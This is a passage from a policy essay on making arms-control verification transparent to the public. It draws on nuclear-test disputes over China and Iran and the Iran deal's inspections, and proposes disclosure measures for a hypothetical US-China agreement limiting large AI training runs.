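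Others checked what they could. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of tunnels at Lop Nur, China's test site, taken before and after the date, and saw no significant change. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese think tank JIIA, noted that the CTBTO had located the two small events more than 100 km from the site. Kitov re-examined that day's seismic records in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) and set out three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, analysts had missed it, or it had not happened.

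Public seismic records gave a much clearer answer about Iran. After a magnitude 4.5 tremor there on 5 October 2024, rumours spread that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon. *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) used records from 22 stations to show that a geological fault had slipped. The CTBTO also found that it was an earthquake, using more than 25 stations in its own network. Most people can't read a seismogram, but they can understand that two separate groups reached the same answer.

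| Evidence | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| The CTBTO's own data | Governments that have signed the treaty get all of it and judge for themselves. Researchers can get it for approved purposes, under contract | Ordinary citizens have no general right to it |
| Public seismic records, Iran, 2024 | Whether the tremor was an earthquake | Little that mattered to the dispute |
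| US statements about China, 2026 | Whether the signal justified the official's certainty | Any secret intelligence behind the accusation |
| Commercial satellite images, China, 2020 | Whether one group of tunnels had visibly changed | Work underground or elsewhere on the site |

The outsiders showed that Yeaw had claimed too much, but they could not show that he was wrong. He declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence, and only experts allowed to see any such intelligence could have taken the argument further. This is the best reason to give sceptics' experts access to secret evidence as well as public data.

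This measure could embarrass the government that adopts it, because it may get an inconclusive verdict like Dando's: "We can't really confirm or deny". Sceptics may also appoint somebody no evidence would satisfy, so both sides should write down beforehand what would count as a good result. The host has to cooperate too. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish think tank PISM, a US report in 2020 noted that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on its territory. AI companies would object to outsiders handling their models. The experts could study test results and logs in a secure room instead, but many of the best qualified would work for a competitor.

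### Explaining the secrets

Members of Congress learned from the press who would take the samples at Parchin. When a government can't publish such terms, it can still publish a list of what it is withholding, with the reason for each item, who has read it and when it might be released. For an AI agreement, the list might include a data centre's wiring plans, withheld because they would help a thief steal the model inside.

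Governments have sometimes disclosed surprisingly sensitive information. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But they told inspectors or each other, not necessarily the public.

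The evidence that review by cleared legislators helps is thin. PISM (2026) observes that authorised members of Congress had not disputed the intelligence on China's alleged test, and infers that the agencies had high confidence in it. But silence can also mean that members hadn't read the intelligence or weren't free to discuss it. Requiring the reviewers to publish a short conclusion and how many of them disagreed with it would be better.

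Such a committee might split by party, as Congress did in 2015, and then the public would learn very little. The other country would also have to agree to the review, and negotiators should get its consent before they sign, because it will have little reason to agree afterwards.

### Reports and panels

The IAEA's first reports after the Iran deal took effect left out so much detail that outside experts could not check its conclusions. An AI agreement could instead specify what inspectors must publish. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a check in which auditors would send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what work it was doing. They could publish how many puzzles they sent and how many chips answered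 late, along with how many visits inspectors requested, how long each took to arrange and how many the host refused.

A good report would list separately what inspectors observed, what they concluded and what they could not check, because a conclusion alone can mislead. On 6 February 2026, for example, the CTBTO said it had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". Eleven days later it mentioned the two small events its instruments had recorded. Both statements were accurate, but someone who read only the first might have thought the instruments had recorded nothing.

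Reports could reveal to competitors how much computing power a company has. A record of reports would also take time to build. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI. Inspectors could then publish a few years of results before governments relied on them for anything very important.

Citizen panels would address a different problem from 2015, when support for the deal depended on how polls worded the question. The Program for Public Consultation's *After Weighing Options, Majority Approves Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015) reports that the Maryland researchers briefed their panel before asking its opinion, and posted the whole questionnaire online so that anyone could go through the same exercise. But the political parties still disagreed after the briefing.

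A panel would be more useful before the talks end, when officials can still change the terms or correct a misleading explanation. It costs little compared with the other measures. A government could write a flattering briefing and then advertise the result, so experts from both sides should have to approve the briefing.

### Does openness matter if politicians disagree?

One could argue that this effort would be better spent winning over the other party's leaders. Most members of Congress and many voters sided with their party in 2015, and favourable IAEA reports did not stop President Trump from leaving the deal. If Republican leaders had supported the deal, most Americans would probably never have heard of its 24-day process for resolving disputes over inspectors' access.

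This is largely right about popularity, but politicians also need reasons. A sceptical senator can more easily support an agreement if an expert she chose has seen the evidence, and the Senate vote on the Iran deal was close enough for even a few such senators to matter. Leaders can also all be wrong, and then their consensus does not protect citizens. Nobody has compared an open inspection scheme with a secretive one under the same political conditions, so we cannot say how many votes openness would have changed in 2015.

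Another objection is that disclosure helps cheats. A country that knows the CTBTO's 500-tonne limit can plan to stay under it. US officials claim China tried to evade detection by setting off its device in a large cavity, which muffles the shock. Dando estimated that a signal like the one detected in Kazakhstan would normally mean an explosion of perhaps tens of tonnes, but that a cavity could hide hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union both experimented with cavities decades ago, and China's scientists could presumably have estimated the network's sensitivity themselves, so the published limit probably told them little. AI monitoring is newer, so a cheat could learn more from a detailed account of how it works.

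Openness can also give opponents material to misuse. During the rumours of October 2024, people posted a seismogram from a station in Armenia as proof that Iran had tested a nuclear bomb. Fernando and colleagues found that it showed a different tremor, about seven hours before the earthquake that prompted the rumours. The CTBTO's correction came four days after the earthquake and got fewer than 5,000 views on X, while the most widely seen false post got more than 30,000.

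But the first claim of a nuclear test had appeared within half an hour of the earthquake, before anyone is known to have posted a seismogram. The data did not start the rumour but made it look more scientific, and experts then used data to refute it. Persian-language news outlets, which more often interviewed local experts, mostly reported the event accurately. An AI inspectorate that publishes data should therefore have people ready to explain it within hours.

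### A hypothetical access clause

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban undeclared training runs that use 10,000 or more advanced AI chips. Everything that follows is hypothetical, including the numbers. The access clause reads:

> Inspectors may ask either government about any building where they suspect an undeclared training run. The government must answer within 3 days and must preserve all chips and records in the building. If inspectors then request access, the government may propose another way to settle the matter. Unless the inspectors accept it, the government must let them in within 10 days of the request.

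In Iran's case the preliminary questions had no deadline, and here they do. There is also no commission to vote on disputes, because a commission of two rivals would usually be deadlocked. Officials could explain the clause to the public like this:

> The other government can lawfully keep inspectors waiting for at most 13 days, with 3 to answer questions and 10 to settle a dispute. Most visits should happen sooner. If it still refuses, it has broken the agreement, but inspectors cannot force their way in. We want to catch any run that uses 10,000 chips for 90 days before it is half finished, though we may miss smaller ones. An operator can delete files in seconds, but it would struggle to remove that many chips in 13 days without leaving signs. When we gave a test team 13 days to clear a site, inspectors caught it in 17 of 20 trials. Inspectors also need to know where to look. Our intelligence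 agencies think they would probably notice such a site within 30 days, but we cannot publish their reasons without exposing their sources. Nine members of Congress from both parties have read the assessment, and seven agree with it while two do not. Inspectors will publish every request, delay and refusal each quarter.

The table sorts the main claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would help the public judge it |
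|---|---|---|
| The longest lawful wait is 13 days | Readers can check it in the published text | Officials state the limit before the talks end |
| Inspectors will publish every refusal | Readers can check the promise in the text | Regular reports show whether they keep it |
| An operator could not clear the site unnoticed in 13 days | Only experts can check it | Staged violations, with sceptics' experts examining the results |
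| Halfway through a run is early enough | Only experts can check it, and it is partly a political judgement | Officials state the standard early, and a briefed panel considers it |
| Agencies would probably notice a site within 30 days | It rests on secret evidence | Officials explain the secrecy, and cleared legislators review the assessment |

A sceptic's expert would quickly find weak points. If the agencies notice the site on day 30 and the other government uses all 13 days, inspectors enter on day 43, with two days to reach a conclusion before the halfway point. Catching the test team 17 times out of 20 also leaves much uncertainty, since with so few trials the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

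A citizen panel could test whether people understand officials' explanation of the inspections. If half the panel came away thinking that inspectors wait 13 days before every visit, a mistake Senator Schumer's wording encouraged in 2015, officials would need to rewrite the explanation.

The test result also doesn't measure the chance of finding sites that nobody suspects. If the agencies had a 60% chance of noticing a site in time, and inspectors then succeeded 85% of the time, the overall chance of catching a violation would be about 51%. Voters could not calculate this, because the 60% figure would be in the secret assessment. The cleared legislators could, and the agreement's supporters should ask them to say publicly whether the overall chance is above or below 50%.
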